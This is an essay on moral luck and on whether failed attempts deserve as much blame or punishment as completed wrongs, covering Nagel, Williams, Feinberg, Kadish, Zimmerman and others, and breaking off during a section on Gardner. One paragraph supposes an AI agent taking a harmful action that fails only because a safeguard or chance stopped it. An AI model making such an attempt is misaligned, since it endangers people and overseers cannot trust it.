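# Moral luck and whether failed AI misconduct should count as gravely as successful misconduct

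## What is moral luck, and how does a failed attempt raise it?

Moral luck occurs when people correctly judge someone for something that depended in significant part on factors beyond that person's control. In the standard example, two would-be murderers make the same plan and fire from the same distance with the same aim. One victim stands still and dies, while the other trips just as the bullet reaches head height and survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a similar pair and notes that we seem to blame the killer more than the man who missed, even though neither controlled whether his victim tripped. This is a case of moral luck if we are right to blame the killer more, but if we are wrong, many everyday judgments need correcting.

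Philosophers discussed the puzzle of moral luck before it had that name. Immanuel Kant held in the eighteenth century that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing. Adam Smith, writing somewhat earlier, thought that everyone accepts in the abstract that only intentions earn praise or blame, but that hardly anyone's feelings follow this rule in particular cases. Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a symposium with Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Lang (2018) argues in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that the debate since then owes much more to Nagel than to Williams, whose essay fits awkwardly into the literature it started.

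### The vocabulary of attempts

An attempt is an action taken to bring about a result, here a wrongful one. If the harm that the agent intended or risked occurs, the wrong is a completed offence. A last-act attempt is a failed attempt in which the agent did everything it meant to do. The gunman whose victim tripped made a last-act attempt, because he had already pulled the trigger. In an interrupted attempt, something stops the agent before it has done everything it meant to do. The gunman's attempt would have been interrupted if a passer-by had knocked him down while he was still raising the rifle.

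Both versions are thwarted actions. A thwarted action fails because a person, a safeguard or chance stopped it, not because the agent gave up. A man who lowers the rifle because he cannot go through with it has also failed to kill anyone, but his action was not thwarted, since he stopped himself.

The philosophers' comparison of two gunmen works only if the failure is a last-act attempt, meaning that the gunman who fails has done everything he thought necessary to kill. Only the outcome then separates him from the killer. If a passer-by intervenes earlier, we do not know that he would have fired, because he might have lost his nerve in the final second. Judging him exactly as we judge the killer would mean judging him partly for a choice he never got to make, which needs a separate argument.

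Attempts also differ from risks. Much of the literature relies on cases like that of two equally drunk drivers, one of whom kills a pedestrian while the other meets an empty street. Neither driver was trying to hit anybody, but the gunman was trying to kill, so conclusions about the drivers may not apply to him.

### Three questions about the man who missed

When someone tries to do wrong and fails, we can ask how blameworthy he is, how much the state should punish him, and what other people should do next. People arguing about failed wrongdoing often switch between these questions, but answering one does not settle the others.

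Blameworthiness concerns the blame or punishment a wrongdoer deserves for the wrong, apart from any good the punishment does. A sentencing decision may also consider other things, such as deterrence. One can therefore think the two gunmen equally blameworthy and still favour different sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inference from equal blame to equal punishment requires the further premise that justified punishment tracks moral blame, and philosophers have questioned both that premise and the claim of equal blame.

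Deciding what to do next is even further removed from judging blame. Somebody should take the rifle away and protect the intended victim, even if the gunman turns out to be insane and not blameworthy at all. Failed and successful attempts also call for different responses, for reasons unrelated to how wicked the gunman was. The failed attempt is in one respect more urgent, because the target is still alive, but only the successful killing leaves a bereaved family with a claim to amends.

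### The Control Principle

The unease about blaming the two gunmen differently comes from the Control Principle, the principle that we can morally judge people for something only to the extent that it was under their control. It follows that two people should receive the same moral judgment if they differ only in ways they could not control.

The principle feels intuitive. If a woman treads on your foot, you are annoyed with her, but when you learn that somebody pushed her, you no longer have a reason to be. Similarly, if two drivers are both sober, careful and within the speed limit, and one of them kills a dog that runs in front of his car, we expect him to feel worse than the other driver, but we do not judge him more harshly.

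With the corollary in hand, the trouble over the gunmen comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. If two people differ only in what neither of them controlled, they are equally blameworthy.
2. The two gunmen differ only in what neither of them controlled.
3. The killer is more blameworthy than the man who missed.

The second claim is true because we built the example that way, although in real cases we seldom know this much about two people's minds. The disagreement is therefore about the other two. Subjectivists hold that what an agent deserves depends on what the agent intended, believed and chose, not on results, so they reject the third claim. Objectivists reject the first, because they hold that the harm actually caused can add to what the agent deserves.

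In this dispute, "luck" means a lack of control, regardless of the odds. A good marksman at close range will probably hit his victim, but the hit is still partly luck because it depends on the victim staying on his feet. Luck therefore affects the marksman who kills as much as the one who misses.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) argues that to blame a man is to judge him, which goes beyond saying that an event, or even his existence, is bad. Suppose he hands someone a poisoned drink and that person dies. We withdraw our judgment if we learn that his arm moved involuntarily, that someone forced him, or that he didn't know about the poison, even though the death is just as bad. Nagel worries that what we do depends on things outside our control in many more ways than these standard excuses cover, and that we go on judging people anyway.

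He sorts those ways into four kinds.

Resultant luck, also called outcome luck, is luck in how an action turns out. A driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked has at most a minor lapse to blame himself for if no child runs into the road. If a child does run out and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death, though his negligence is the same in both cases. The gunmen are another example. In Nagel's version, an assailant's culpability appears to depend on whether the victim was wearing a bullet-proof vest or a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

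Circumstantial luck concerns the situations and tests a person faces. Nagel imagines a man who became an officer in a concentration camp but might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there quietly, but might have become such an officer if he had stayed. We condemn the officer but not the businessman.

Constitutive luck is luck in what kind of person someone is, including their inclinations and temperament. An envious man may congratulate his rival warmly and never act against him. We still consider his envy a fault, although he did not choose it and may be unable to get rid of it.

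Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine what one does. Even a bare act of will has causes that began before the agent had any say. This is the traditional problem of free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consider the category redundant because luck in constitution and luck in circumstances together already cover it.

Nagel describes someone who negligently leaves a baby in a bath with the water running, then remembers. As he runs upstairs, he already knows that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that if it has not he has merely been careless. A bystander could make the same two judgments before knowing the outcome. The example shows that our harsher judgment of bad results follows a settled pattern and is not just a reaction to the shock of seeing them. The judgment could still be mistaken, since people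 can also foresee reactions of their own that they regard as unreasonable.

Nagel also suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt, overall culpability seems to correspond to the product of the mental fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This rough formula captures how people ordinarily assign heavy blame for a small lapse that kills a child. Taken literally, though, it fails for attempts. If a bullet passes over a man's head and does no harm, the formula multiplies the gunman's fault by zero, yet nobody thinks he is blameless. An accurate formula would have to preserve a good part of the blame when no harm occurs, and subjectivists and objectivists disagree about how much.

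### The regress to an extensionless point

The obvious remedy is to apply the Control Principle more strictly and judge the gunman whose victim tripped only on what he controlled. The first thing this excludes is the victim's fall, which is the whole difference between the gunman and the killer. We are left judging his intention, or his decision to fire, which is roughly where Smith thought all praise and blame belong.

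Luck also affects the gunman's decision to shoot. Nagel borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's remark that a coughing fit can interfere with a man's decision as surely as some other accident can interfere with his bullet. More importantly, the gunman would never have formed the intention to kill if he had not met his victim, and whether they met was largely circumstantial luck. Judging him for what he would have chosen in various situations does not remove luck either, because those choices depend on his temperament and upbringing, which is constitutive luck. If we look behind his character for an act of will that is his alone, we find that it too had causes. If we exclude everything that depends on luck, the area of legitimate moral judgment shrinks, in Nagel's phrase, to an "extensionless point".

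The principle that seemed to require only that we treat the two gunmen alike could therefore excuse them both. Objectivists have since used this regress against subjectivists who want to stop it at the intention.

Nagel considers and rejects two ways to resolve the problem. One is to conclude that the Control Principle is a plausible generalisation that counterexamples have shown to be false. He replies that the principle is more than a generalisation, because when we learn of a new respect in which a person lacked control, we feel the force of the excuse directly and don't merely deduce it from the principle. He compares this to scepticism about knowledge, in which our ordinary standards for challenging a belief, applied consistently, seem to undermine all beliefs without the addition of any unreasonable standard.

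The other response is to accept that luck affects what people are responsible for. If the wind or the victim's footing had been different, there would have been no murder, but the killer did commit one and is responsible for it. Nagel thinks this response leaves room for all the normal excuses, and that its only defect is that it doesn't explain why doubts about responsibility arise at all. If responsibility for what one actually did were that straightforward, it would be hard to see why discounting luck ever seemed necessary.

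Nagel himself thinks that in a sense the problem has no solution. We see ourselves from the inside as the source of what we do, and we extend this view to others when we blame them. Seen from the outside, however, actions are events and people are things, and each action belongs to a sequence that started long before the agent. The more fully we take this outside view, the less we can credit to a responsible self. We can still deplore or celebrate the events that remain, but we cannot blame or praise them. Denying determinism does not help, because an uncaused event is no more the agent's doing than a caused one. But Nagel adds that how far a solution is possible depends on whether the conflict between the two views is to some degree only apparent, and he has nothing to offer on that question.

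Few philosophers have been content with Nagel's conclusion. One way to avoid it is to restrict the Control Principle so that it rules out luck in results but tolerates luck in character and circumstances. Anyone who does this needs a better reason for drawing the line there than the wish to avoid the conclusion.

### Williams and the painter

In *Moral Luck*, the revised version of his symposium paper, Williams (1981) attacks a view of morality that he finds in its purest form in Kant and in a weaker form in most people. On this view, moral value is both immune to luck and the supreme kind of value. Immunity to luck would be little consolation if moral value did not matter much. Together, the two claims are attractive because they imply that what matters most is equally open to everyone, even though health, talent and money are unfairly distributed.

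Lang observes that the agents in Nagel's cases are blameworthy however things turn out, and luck affects only how blameworthy they are. Williams asks whether luck can put someone partly beyond moral assessment.

Williams's example is a painter he calls Gauguin, though he does not claim to follow the real man's life. Gauguin recognises other people's claims on him and knows what harm he will do by neglecting them. He leaves for Tahiti anyway because he thinks he can fulfil his potential as a painter only there. He cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Williams maintains that only success can justify the choice, so Gauguin has no basis for thinking he was justified unless and until he succeeds.

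Williams considers a few moral rules that might have permitted the departure beforehand and finds them absurd. A rule that permits great artists to abandon their obligations is useless to a man who does not yet know whether he is one. If the rule permits it to those who are convinced of their greatness, it rewards self-delusion. If it requires reasonable conviction, it is unclear how he could have reached it, and Williams asks whether he should have consulted professors of art.

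Failures count against Gauguin in different ways. If he is injured on the voyage and never paints again, the luck is extrinsic, or external to the project. He lacks a justification, but nothing has shown that he was wrong, and he will never find out whether he was. If he instead reaches Tahiti, works for years, and turns out to be mediocre, the failure is intrinsic to the project and leaves him positively unjustified. Williams writes that what would prove him wrong would "not just be that it failed, but that he failed". Intrinsic luck can lie partly outside the agent. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and whether that life can bear the weight she puts on it depends on him as well as on her. Her project would have failed if Vronsky had killed himself, but it would only have ended if he had died in an accident.

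On Williams's account, success can justify Gauguin's decision because the outcome shapes the person who later looks back on it. If Gauguin becomes a great painter, he draws much of the meaning of his life from that fact and cannot fundamentally regret the decision that led to it. If he fails, he has nothing to set against his regret. This applies only to choices on which a person stakes the meaning of his life, and even if he succeeds, the people he hurt may still have good reason to complain.

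Critics have raised several objections to the argument. Nagel argues that if success cannot justify Gauguin to other people, his feelings about it may be basic to him without being moral. He thinks a moral verdict would have to imply that one could have said in advance that leaving would be justified if Gauguin became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* challenges the argument's foundation on the grounds that, on the usual view, whether a decision was rational depends on what the person had reason to believe when he made it. A painter who simply trusted to luck was therefore irrational even if his paintings are superb. Lang considers six accounts of what might justify Gauguin and concludes that even the best lets the defender of morality readily reply that Gauguin merely left morality rather than escaping it.

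### The lorry driver and agent-regret

Later writers routinely mention another of Williams's examples, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who saw it will feel regret, in the sense of wishing it had not happened. The driver will feel something different from what even a passenger sitting next to him feels. Williams calls this agent-regret, which a person can feel only towards his own past actions and which typically shows in a wish to make some kind of amends.

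*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes agent-regret as distress at bad consequences that we caused but are not morally responsible for. Williams uses the term more broadly, to include regret over voluntary choices such as Gauguin's.

Friends will rightly try to talk the driver out of the feeling, but we would wonder about a driver who let them do so too easily. Williams distinguishes agent-regret from merely accepting that one ought to pay for the damage by asking whether the agent would still feel uneasy if an insurer compensated the victim in full. An agent who would feel no unease regards the event as an outsider would, as a cost that somebody had to bear. Compensation would not settle the unease of a driver who had killed a child. Williams thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to have such feelings, because much of what we have done, and so of who we are, was never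 fully under our control.

A more deflationary explanation is that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a real driver can almost never be sure he did everything he could. He might have been a little more alert or driven a little slower, and it is rational for him to wonder. This doubt explains much of what drivers feel after accidents, but it may not explain all of it, since a driver may still want to make amends after an inquiry clears him completely.

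Nagel does not count the faultless lorry driver as a case of moral luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself with. Moral luck, for Nagel, requires some fault, such as failing to check the brakes. The example is therefore of limited use in comparing the two gunmen. It suggests that the killer, unlike the other gunman, has a death to live with, and that this matters to how each should see his own life. It does not show that the killer is more to blame, since the lorry driver also has a death to live with and is not to blame at all. The Gauguin example is even less useful, because his success produces something of value and a murderer's does not.

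In *Moral luck: a postscript*, Williams (1995) explained that he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like an oxymoron, because part of the point of morality, as we commonly conceive it, is to provide "a shelter against luck". He proposed keeping the word "morality" for that system of ideas and using "ethics" more broadly for how people regulate their dealings with one another. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, he accepts that resistance to luck is built into morality in the narrow sense, so that strictly there is no moral luck, but concludes that morality in that sense matters less than we supposed.

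### What the two essays leave open about sentencing

Neither Nagel nor Williams says whether courts should punish failed attempts less severely than completed offences or just as severely. Nagel mentions that attempted murder carries a lighter penalty than murder, but he uses this to illustrate the puzzle and does not defend it. He allows that strict liability, which holds people liable without proof of fault, may have its uses in law, but he calls it irrational as a moral position. Williams sets the subject aside in a footnote, calling punishment and public amends "a different matter". The question now also arises for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and can carry out many steps on their own. An agent can take a harmful action that fails only because a safeguard or chance stopped it, and the people responsible must then decide how seriously to treat the failed attempt.

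## Why do some say a failed attempt deserves as much as a success?

Subjectivists believe that the gunman whose victim tripped deserves as much punishment as the gunman who killed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Punishment should be proportionate to blameworthiness.
2. How blameworthy people are depends only on what they controlled.
3. What made the difference between a last-act attempt and the matching completed offence was outside the agent's control.
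4. So the result should not change the punishment.

The argument has three premises, about proportionality, control and luck. People who would let courts weigh deterrence or public opinion as well as desert reject the proportionality premise, at least as the only rule. An objectivist can accept that punishment should follow desert but reject the control premise by counting the harm done as part of desert. The luck premise has fewer opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Michael Moore points out that a successful murderer controls the killing in the ordinary sense, even though he does not control the wind. Moore is right, but the argument compares two gunmen, neither of whom controlled whether his victim tripped.

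Even if the argument works, it does not determine how long either man should spend in prison. Feinberg (1995), in *Equal Punishment for Failed Attempts*, imagines a code that gives murderers forty years and attempted murderers ten. Legislators could equalise the sentences by raising the lower to forty, cutting the higher to ten, or setting both at twenty-five. He regards his position as a demand for consistency, neither harsher nor more lenient than the present law.

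### From Adam Smith to the modern reformers

Plato discussed failed killings in the *Laws*, and modern writers disagree about which side he took. Feinberg quotes him as saying that the failed killer deserves no pity and should stand trial for murder. Kadish (1994), in *The Criminal Law and the Luck of the Draw*, cites the same part for the idea that a lesser penalty expresses gratitude to the gods.

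Adam Smith wrote that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the "intention or affection of the heart" and to the design behind an action, but that people's feelings don't follow this rule. In his account, relief softens our sense of how atrocious the conduct was when an attempt fails, and grief sharpens it when the attempt succeeds. Smith called this an "irregularity" in everyone's sentiments and thought it had made the laws of all nations laxer towards failed attempts. If he is right about the cause, our greater anger at a successful attempt is a response to what happened to the victim and isn't evidence about the attacker.

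In 1968, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why the "accidental fact" that an intended harm did not occur should be a reason to punish someone less when they may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked". Danger and wickedness correspond to two purposes of punishment, preventing crime and giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Anyone who defends lighter sentences for failed attempts therefore needs to show that the result matters to at least one of these purposes.

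Kadish, a criminal lawyer at Berkeley, argues that whether the harm occurs matters neither to what an offender deserves nor to preventing crime. He describes a man who stabbed his son, served several months of a two-year sentence for what Kadish treats as attempted murder, and was paroled. Three months later the son, still in hospital from the attack, died, and the prosecutor charged the father with murder. The father had done nothing more to earn the heavier charge. He had not become more dangerous when his son died, and he would not have deserved less if a better surgeon had been available. Kadish compares lighter punishment for failed attempts to a law that halves the punishment for crimes committed on the night of a half-moon, which would neither prevent crime nor reflect any difference in guilt. He concedes that lighter sentences for failure might reduce the total amount of punishment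 without weakening deterrence, but he does not think this justifies the usual difference in sentences.

The English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth argued in 1988 that someone who fails to carry out a criminal intention because of chance or misjudgment is no less culpable for having failed. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, writing with Stephen Morse, built a general theory of criminal law on a similar idea in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They hold that people deserve punishment for choosing to impose unjustified risks on others, regardless of the outcome.

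These writers differ over what to do about existing law. Feinberg would no longer require a death in the law of homicide and would create a single offence, "Wrongful Homicidal Behavior", covering killing, trying to kill and culpably risking a death. Courts could still distinguish degrees of the offence by motive or premeditation, but not by luck. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, sets equal penalties for attempts and completed crimes only for some offences. Kadish thinks the present rule is irrational but is more cautious than Feinberg about changing it. He worries that our beliefs about harm, guilt and innocence depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands, and that reformers who attack one of them may damage others worth keeping.

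### Luck before the choice and luck after it

Nagel described a regress that threatens the control premise, which holds that people deserve blame only for what they control. Nobody controls their upbringing or the situations they meet, so applying the premise strictly would excuse both the gunman who succeeds and the one who fails.

Kadish replies that luck before a choice differs from luck after it. Someone who betrays a friend may have been unlucky to face the temptation, but we blame him for choosing to betray. If what happens afterwards also affects how much blame he deserves, his blame depends partly on something other than his choice. Kadish cites the philosopher David Lewis for a similar contrast. If two people would both give in to temptation but only one meets it, only that one has acted wickedly. But a gunman who hits and a gunman who misses do not differ in what they are like or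 in how they act.

This gives subjectivists a reason to stop the regress at the choice, but it weakens their control premise. Kadish claims that desert depends on what people choose, even though they don't control the circumstances in which they choose. That weaker claim is enough to imply that the two gunmen deserve the same. Objectivists can still ask why so much luck before the shot may affect what someone deserves when luck after it may not, and Kadish's appeal to the "settled moral understanding" will not persuade those who understand morality differently.

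The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by David Enoch (2019) that could support judging failed and successful attempts alike. Enoch considers a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge whether her decision was rational by the odds as she knew them, so a miss does not make it irrational. Enoch argues that we have reason to want moral assessment to work the same way, because how well a person chose is a better guide to their future conduct than how the choice turned out. Anyone persuaded by Williams's Gauguin example will reject the claim that a bad outcome leaves the coach's decision rational, since Williams thinks the outcome can settle whether a choice was justified.

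Matt Talbert (2024) compares two shootings. In one, two assassins hit a victim whom either bullet would have killed. In the other, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit him. Which assassins contributed more to a death depends on one's theory of causation, but Talbert finds it implausible that we need such a theory to decide how blameworthy they are. He concludes that the size of a person's causal contribution does not affect how much blame they deserve. He then argues that the outcome does not affect it either, since it could matter only through the person's causal connection to it. An objectivist might answer that causing a death adds to the blame however small the contribution. Talbert's argument therefore works better against people who think that blame increases with the contribution.

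### The arguments that Feinberg rejects

Feinberg examines four arguments for punishing failure less, and finds it puzzling that good thinkers rely on them.

The criminal lawyers Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott wrote that because criminal law aims to prevent harm, "there can be no crime without harm". This would make harm, rather than blameworthiness, the condition of punishment, so it conflicts with the proportionality premise. Feinberg objects that their argument would make attempted murder no crime at all. The argument also misapplies the sound principle that legislators should prohibit only kinds of conduct that tend to harm others. Shooting at people is certainly that kind of conduct, but it doesn't follow that a court should punish only shooters who hit someone.

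The next argument against the control premise involves a confusion about words. If Sadie is more blameworthy than Sally, it may seem that Sadie must be to blame *for more*, and so must have caused more harm. Feinberg thinks this reasoning comes from tort law, where courts make people pay for the losses they cause, so someone who causes no loss owes nothing. Criminal courts instead punish people for breaking laws against dangerous conduct, which can be just as bad when nobody gets hurt. Feinberg suspects that phrases like "making criminals pay" encourage people to mix up the two kinds of law.

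Other writers appeal to democracy to defend punishing completed offences more than failed attempts. Nearly every developed legal system does this, most people appear to approve, and George Fletcher, another criminal law theorist, thinks the law should respect ordinary people's sensibilities. Feinberg replies that this argument treats three questions as one: which rule is more rational, which is more popular, and which a legislature should adopt. Popularity may be a good reason for a legislature to leave a rule alone, but it does not make the rule rational. He cites Kadish as someone who separates the questions, since Kadish condemns the rule but hesitates to abolish it.

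Fletcher also argues from the emotions. He thinks that a man who tried to kill and missed may properly feel ashamed, but that guilt and remorse are out of place when nothing has changed for the worse. If so, harm seems to be part of what makes people blameworthy, contrary to the control premise. Feinberg disagrees about guilt. He imagines a modern Othello who fires at Desdemona in a jealous rage and just misses. A few hours later, unless he has no conscience, Othello will feel guilty about what he tried to do. People feel guilty about disobeying a moral authority they accept, even when this harms nobody. Fletcher also associates guilt with acts that rupture our relations with others, but Feinberg remarks that shooting at one's wife and missing would rupture the relationship too. Feinberg is readier to agree about remorse, which he understands as an intense wish that an event had not happened.

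Feinberg's replies defeat these four arguments but do not prove the control premise, which he supports mainly by challenging his opponents. Courts already judge blameworthiness by intention, motive, provocation, duress, mistake, mental illness and many other factors that bear on the person's choice or state of mind. He asks whether his opponents want to add a factor that reflects nothing about the person, and how much it should change the verdict. The second question is harder for objectivists, who need to say how much of a murderer's blame comes from the death.

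Lewis suggested a defence of lighter sentences for failed attempts that does not require harm to affect blame. He compared the system to a lottery that everyone who attempts murder enters, in which success brings the heavy penalty and failure the light one. All the entrants run the same kind of risk, so perhaps the system treats them equally. This challenges the proportionality premise, because it lets chance reduce the punishment of people who are equally guilty. Kadish answers that a parent who spanks one child once and the other twice for the same offence treats the second child unfairly, and that this child would be right to feel wronged even after learning that a throw of the dice had decided it. Even if Lewis's defence works, it does not support objectivism, since the winners of a lottery are no less guilty than the losers.

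### Responsible for more, or more responsible

The killer still seems to have something to answer for that the gunman who missed does not. Michael Zimmerman (2002) explains this by distinguishing the scope of responsibility, which is what someone is responsible for, from its degree, which is how responsible he is. Both gunmen are responsible for the plan and the shot, but the killer is also responsible for a death, so his responsibility has a wider scope. Zimmerman holds that both men are nonetheless responsible to the same degree, and he applies the Control Principle only to degree.

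The distinction between scope and degree is easy to overlook because the two usually increase together. A gunman who murders two people on separate days is responsible for more deaths than one who murders once, and he is also more blameworthy, because he twice chose to kill. The two gunmen in our example each made that choice once. With this distinction, a subjectivist can admit the obvious difference between them without contradiction. But an objectivist can accept both terms and still maintain that responsibility for a death raises the degree of blame, so the distinction does not show that the two gunmen are equally blameworthy.

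Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, reach a similar position by asking what it means to say that one person did something worse than another. Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, but Brian kills a pedestrian. Brian's journey was a worse event, in the way that one earthquake is worse than another because it kills more people, but nobody blames an earthquake. It is also true that Brian killed someone and Arnold did not, but people are morally responsible for their actions only under certain descriptions. If Brian's victim had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but we would not hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths. We therefore need a reason to blame Brian under the description "killing" as well as the description "reckless drunken driving", which fits Arnold equally. Anyone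 who simply assumes that "killing" is the right description is already assuming that results matter.

Enoch and Marmor think that responsibility for consequences depends on what the agent could have foreseen when he acted, and in that respect the drivers are alike. They acknowledge that they assume the Control Principle without proving it. They claim it has enough intuitive support that its opponents need very strong reasons to reject it, and that defenders of moral luck have not supplied any. Someone who finds the principle less obvious than the claim that Brian is worse than Arnold will put the burden of proof on the principle's defenders.

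Enoch and Marmor also separate blameworthiness from what they call blame-related reactions, such as punishment, anger and public condemnation. Whether these reactions are justified also depends on other considerations, including how sure we can be of someone's guilt, and an accident may be evidence that a driver was especially reckless. Enoch and Marmor can therefore accept different sentences for Arnold and Brian if something other than blame supports them, and call for reform if nothing does. In the numbered argument, they keep the control premise but do not treat proportionality as the only rule.

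### People who would have done wrong

Zimmerman also discounts luck that affects whether a person acts at all. He imagines George, who shoots and kills his target, and Georg, who is like him in every way except that a truck blocks his line of sight and he never fires. Zimmerman thinks Georg is as culpable as George because Georg would freely have fired if the truck had not been there. He says the same about versions of Georg who fail to kill only because they are too timid, or too deaf to hear the insults that would have enraged them. In some cases, a person has neither done nor planned anything wrong, so the scope of his responsibility is zero, but its degree may equal a murderer's. One example is a man who would have served the Nazis if he had stayed in Germany.

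Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, explains why opponents of luck in circumstances end up judging people by what they would have done. The corollary of the Control Principle is that people who differ only in what they did not control deserve the same assessment. This implies that George, who commits murder, and Georg, whom circumstances kept from acting, are equally culpable, but not that both are as culpable as a murderer usually is. Both could be much less culpable, and we could excuse almost any wrongdoer in the same way, since almost any wrongdoer has an imaginary counterpart like Georg. To keep George's blame at its usual level, Zimmerman needs a fact about Georg that makes him equally bad, and the only obvious candidate is what Georg would have done.

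One of Hanna's counterexamples is Jenny, who lives in an isolated and peaceful utopia. She lacks some of the traits that help people resist tyranny, because she has never needed them, and she would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Zimmerman's view implies that she is as culpable as an actual collaborator, which Hanna finds incredible. He argues that culpable people have failed to respond properly to reasons, and that Jenny has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave in a situation so remote from her life. In another example, Jimmy has promised his wife to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. It seems perverse to judge him as a promise-breaker when he is using his knowledge of his weakness to keep the promise.

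The case of Jenny and Jimmy is a serious problem for the view that people deserve blame for everything they would have done. But it does little to weaken the argument about the two gunmen, since both of them fired. Hanna himself suggests that Georg seems as bad as George partly because Georg was bent on killing and luck frustrated his plan, whereas luck didn't frustrate any plan of Jenny's.

Hanna also denies that the Control Principle entails its corollary. The principle limits what we may judge people for. George had enough control over his shot for us to hold him responsible for it, and that may be all the principle requires. The corollary adds that we must judge him exactly as we judge Georg. If Hanna is right, subjectivists need a separate argument for judging two people alike when they differ only in luck. For the two gunmen, the most likely candidate is Kadish's appeal to their identical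 choices.

### Wolf's nameless virtue

Even if the two gunmen are equally blameworthy, Wolf (2001) thinks they should not feel the same about what they did. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, she discusses two truck drivers who have both neglected their brakes, raising their risk of an accident by ten per cent. One kills a child who runs into the road. He has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning, has his brakes repaired and carries on with his life. Wolf accepts that equal fault deserves equal blame, but both reactions seem right to her. We would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted as calmly as the other, and disturbed if the lucky driver tormented himself as though he had killed someone.

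She explains this by saying that we expect people to have an unnamed virtue, which is taking more responsibility for the consequences of their actions than an impartial judge would assign them. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase he broke even when it is unclear that he was at fault. The virtue resembles generosity, but we don't expect a bystander to offer to pay, although that would be generous too. We expect the offer from the person who broke the vase because we want him to recognise that the breakage has something to do with him. A driver who saw the child's death as an unlucky result of ordinary negligence might judge his own fault correctly and still lack this virtue.

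Wolf adds that we can rank wrongs, but that no principle determines exactly how much guilt or punishment a given degree of fault warrants. The driver who killed the child can therefore blame himself more than the other driver blames himself without believing that he deserves more blame.

She applies the idea to murder only briefly, saying that it would be proper for a successful murderer to feel worse than an unsuccessful one. She also finds equal blame more intuitive for murder and attempted murder than for the reckless drivers, perhaps because everybody knows that murder and attempted murder are both very bad. On her view, then, the killer owes the bereaved family something that the unsuccessful gunman does not owe anyone, but an observer should judge the two gunmen equally blameworthy.

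According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Darren Domsky (2004) replied that Wolf describes only part of our reaction. We want the driver who killed a child to blame himself more, but we also judge that he *is* more to blame, and the virtue Wolf describes does not explain that judgment. Domsky's reply does not challenge her account of the drivers' feelings, but it means that subjectivists must explain the harsher judgment another way, perhaps with Smith's appeal to grief and relief, or accept that it is correct.

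### Attempts that somebody stopped early

The arguments so far apply most directly to last-act attempts, in which the person has done everything they believed necessary to cause the harm. A passer-by who knocks the gunman down before he fires prevents his final choice to shoot as well as the victim's death.

Kadish considers the objection that punishing people before the harm occurs denies them the freedom to make a final choice. He answers that this has no force against someone who has already done what he thought was the last thing necessary. Where more remained to be done, he points out that the law requires substantial steps towards the crime before it counts them as an attempt. He adds that if the missing choice mattered, it would be a reason for no punishment at all, rather than for less. But a lighter sentence could reflect the wrong choices already made. A gunman who has planned a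 murder and raised his rifle has done enough to deserve punishment, even if he has not yet decided to fire.

According to Bittner's *Punishment for Criminal Attempts* (2008), Ashworth would punish only last-act attempts as severely as successes. He would keep a separate offence for other attempts, so that the police can arrest a man before he fires. Bittner notes that Ashworth must then distinguish the two kinds of attempt, which is easy for a shooting but much harder for burglary, larceny or sexual assault.

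Alexander and Ferzan hold that a person becomes culpable for an attempt only when he releases a risk that he believes he can no longer call back, so a man stopped while taking aim does not yet deserve punishment for trying to kill. Zimmerman, by contrast, would judge the same man as a murderer if he would have fired. Hanna reports that Zimmerman has a fallback where we can speak only of probabilities. If Georg had a 99 per cent chance of firing, either he is 99 per cent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 per cent chance that he is just as responsible. Hanna asks us to suppose that the truck moves and Georg, with a clear shot, decides not to take it. It would be absurd to say that he was 99 per cent as culpable as a murderer until that moment and then absolved himself by lowering the rifle.

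## Why do others say that success makes the wrong worse?

Objectivists think that the gunman who killed deserves more punishment than the gunman whose victim tripped, because he has killed somebody. Almost every legal system agrees with them, but Christopher (2004) suggests in *Does Attempted Murder Deserve Greater Punishment than Murder?* that perhaps most criminal law theorists do not. Some objectivists admit that they have no good argument for their view. George Fletcher, for example, wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues could not adequately explain why harm matters. Others have tried to explain it, using very different assumptions about wrongdoers and victims.

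### Moore's argument from guilt

Michael Moore's favourite argument starts from the experience of guilt. If two people try to cause the same harm, or take the same unreasonable risk of it, the one who causes it feels guiltier. Moore infers that this person feels guiltier because he is guiltier. Wolf would say that the extra feeling is agent-regret mixed with ordinary guilt, but Moore doubts that people confuse the two.

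Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, shares Moore's conclusion but thinks this argument is circular. A feeling supports a verdict only if the feeling is appropriate. If "appropriate" means that the killer feels guiltier because he is guiltier, Moore has assumed what he set out to prove. Moore's other test is whether the emotion is virtuous. Compassion is a virtue, for instance, so it would be strange if the judgments of justice it leads to were false. Gardner replies that we must know whether the thought behind an emotion is true before we can call the emotion virtuous, since there is no virtue in getting angry when there is nothing to be angry about. Gardner, who grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s, says he might feel some unease at seeing two men embrace even though he believes there is nothing wrong with it. That unease would come from his upbringing and would not be evidence that the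 men had done something wrong.

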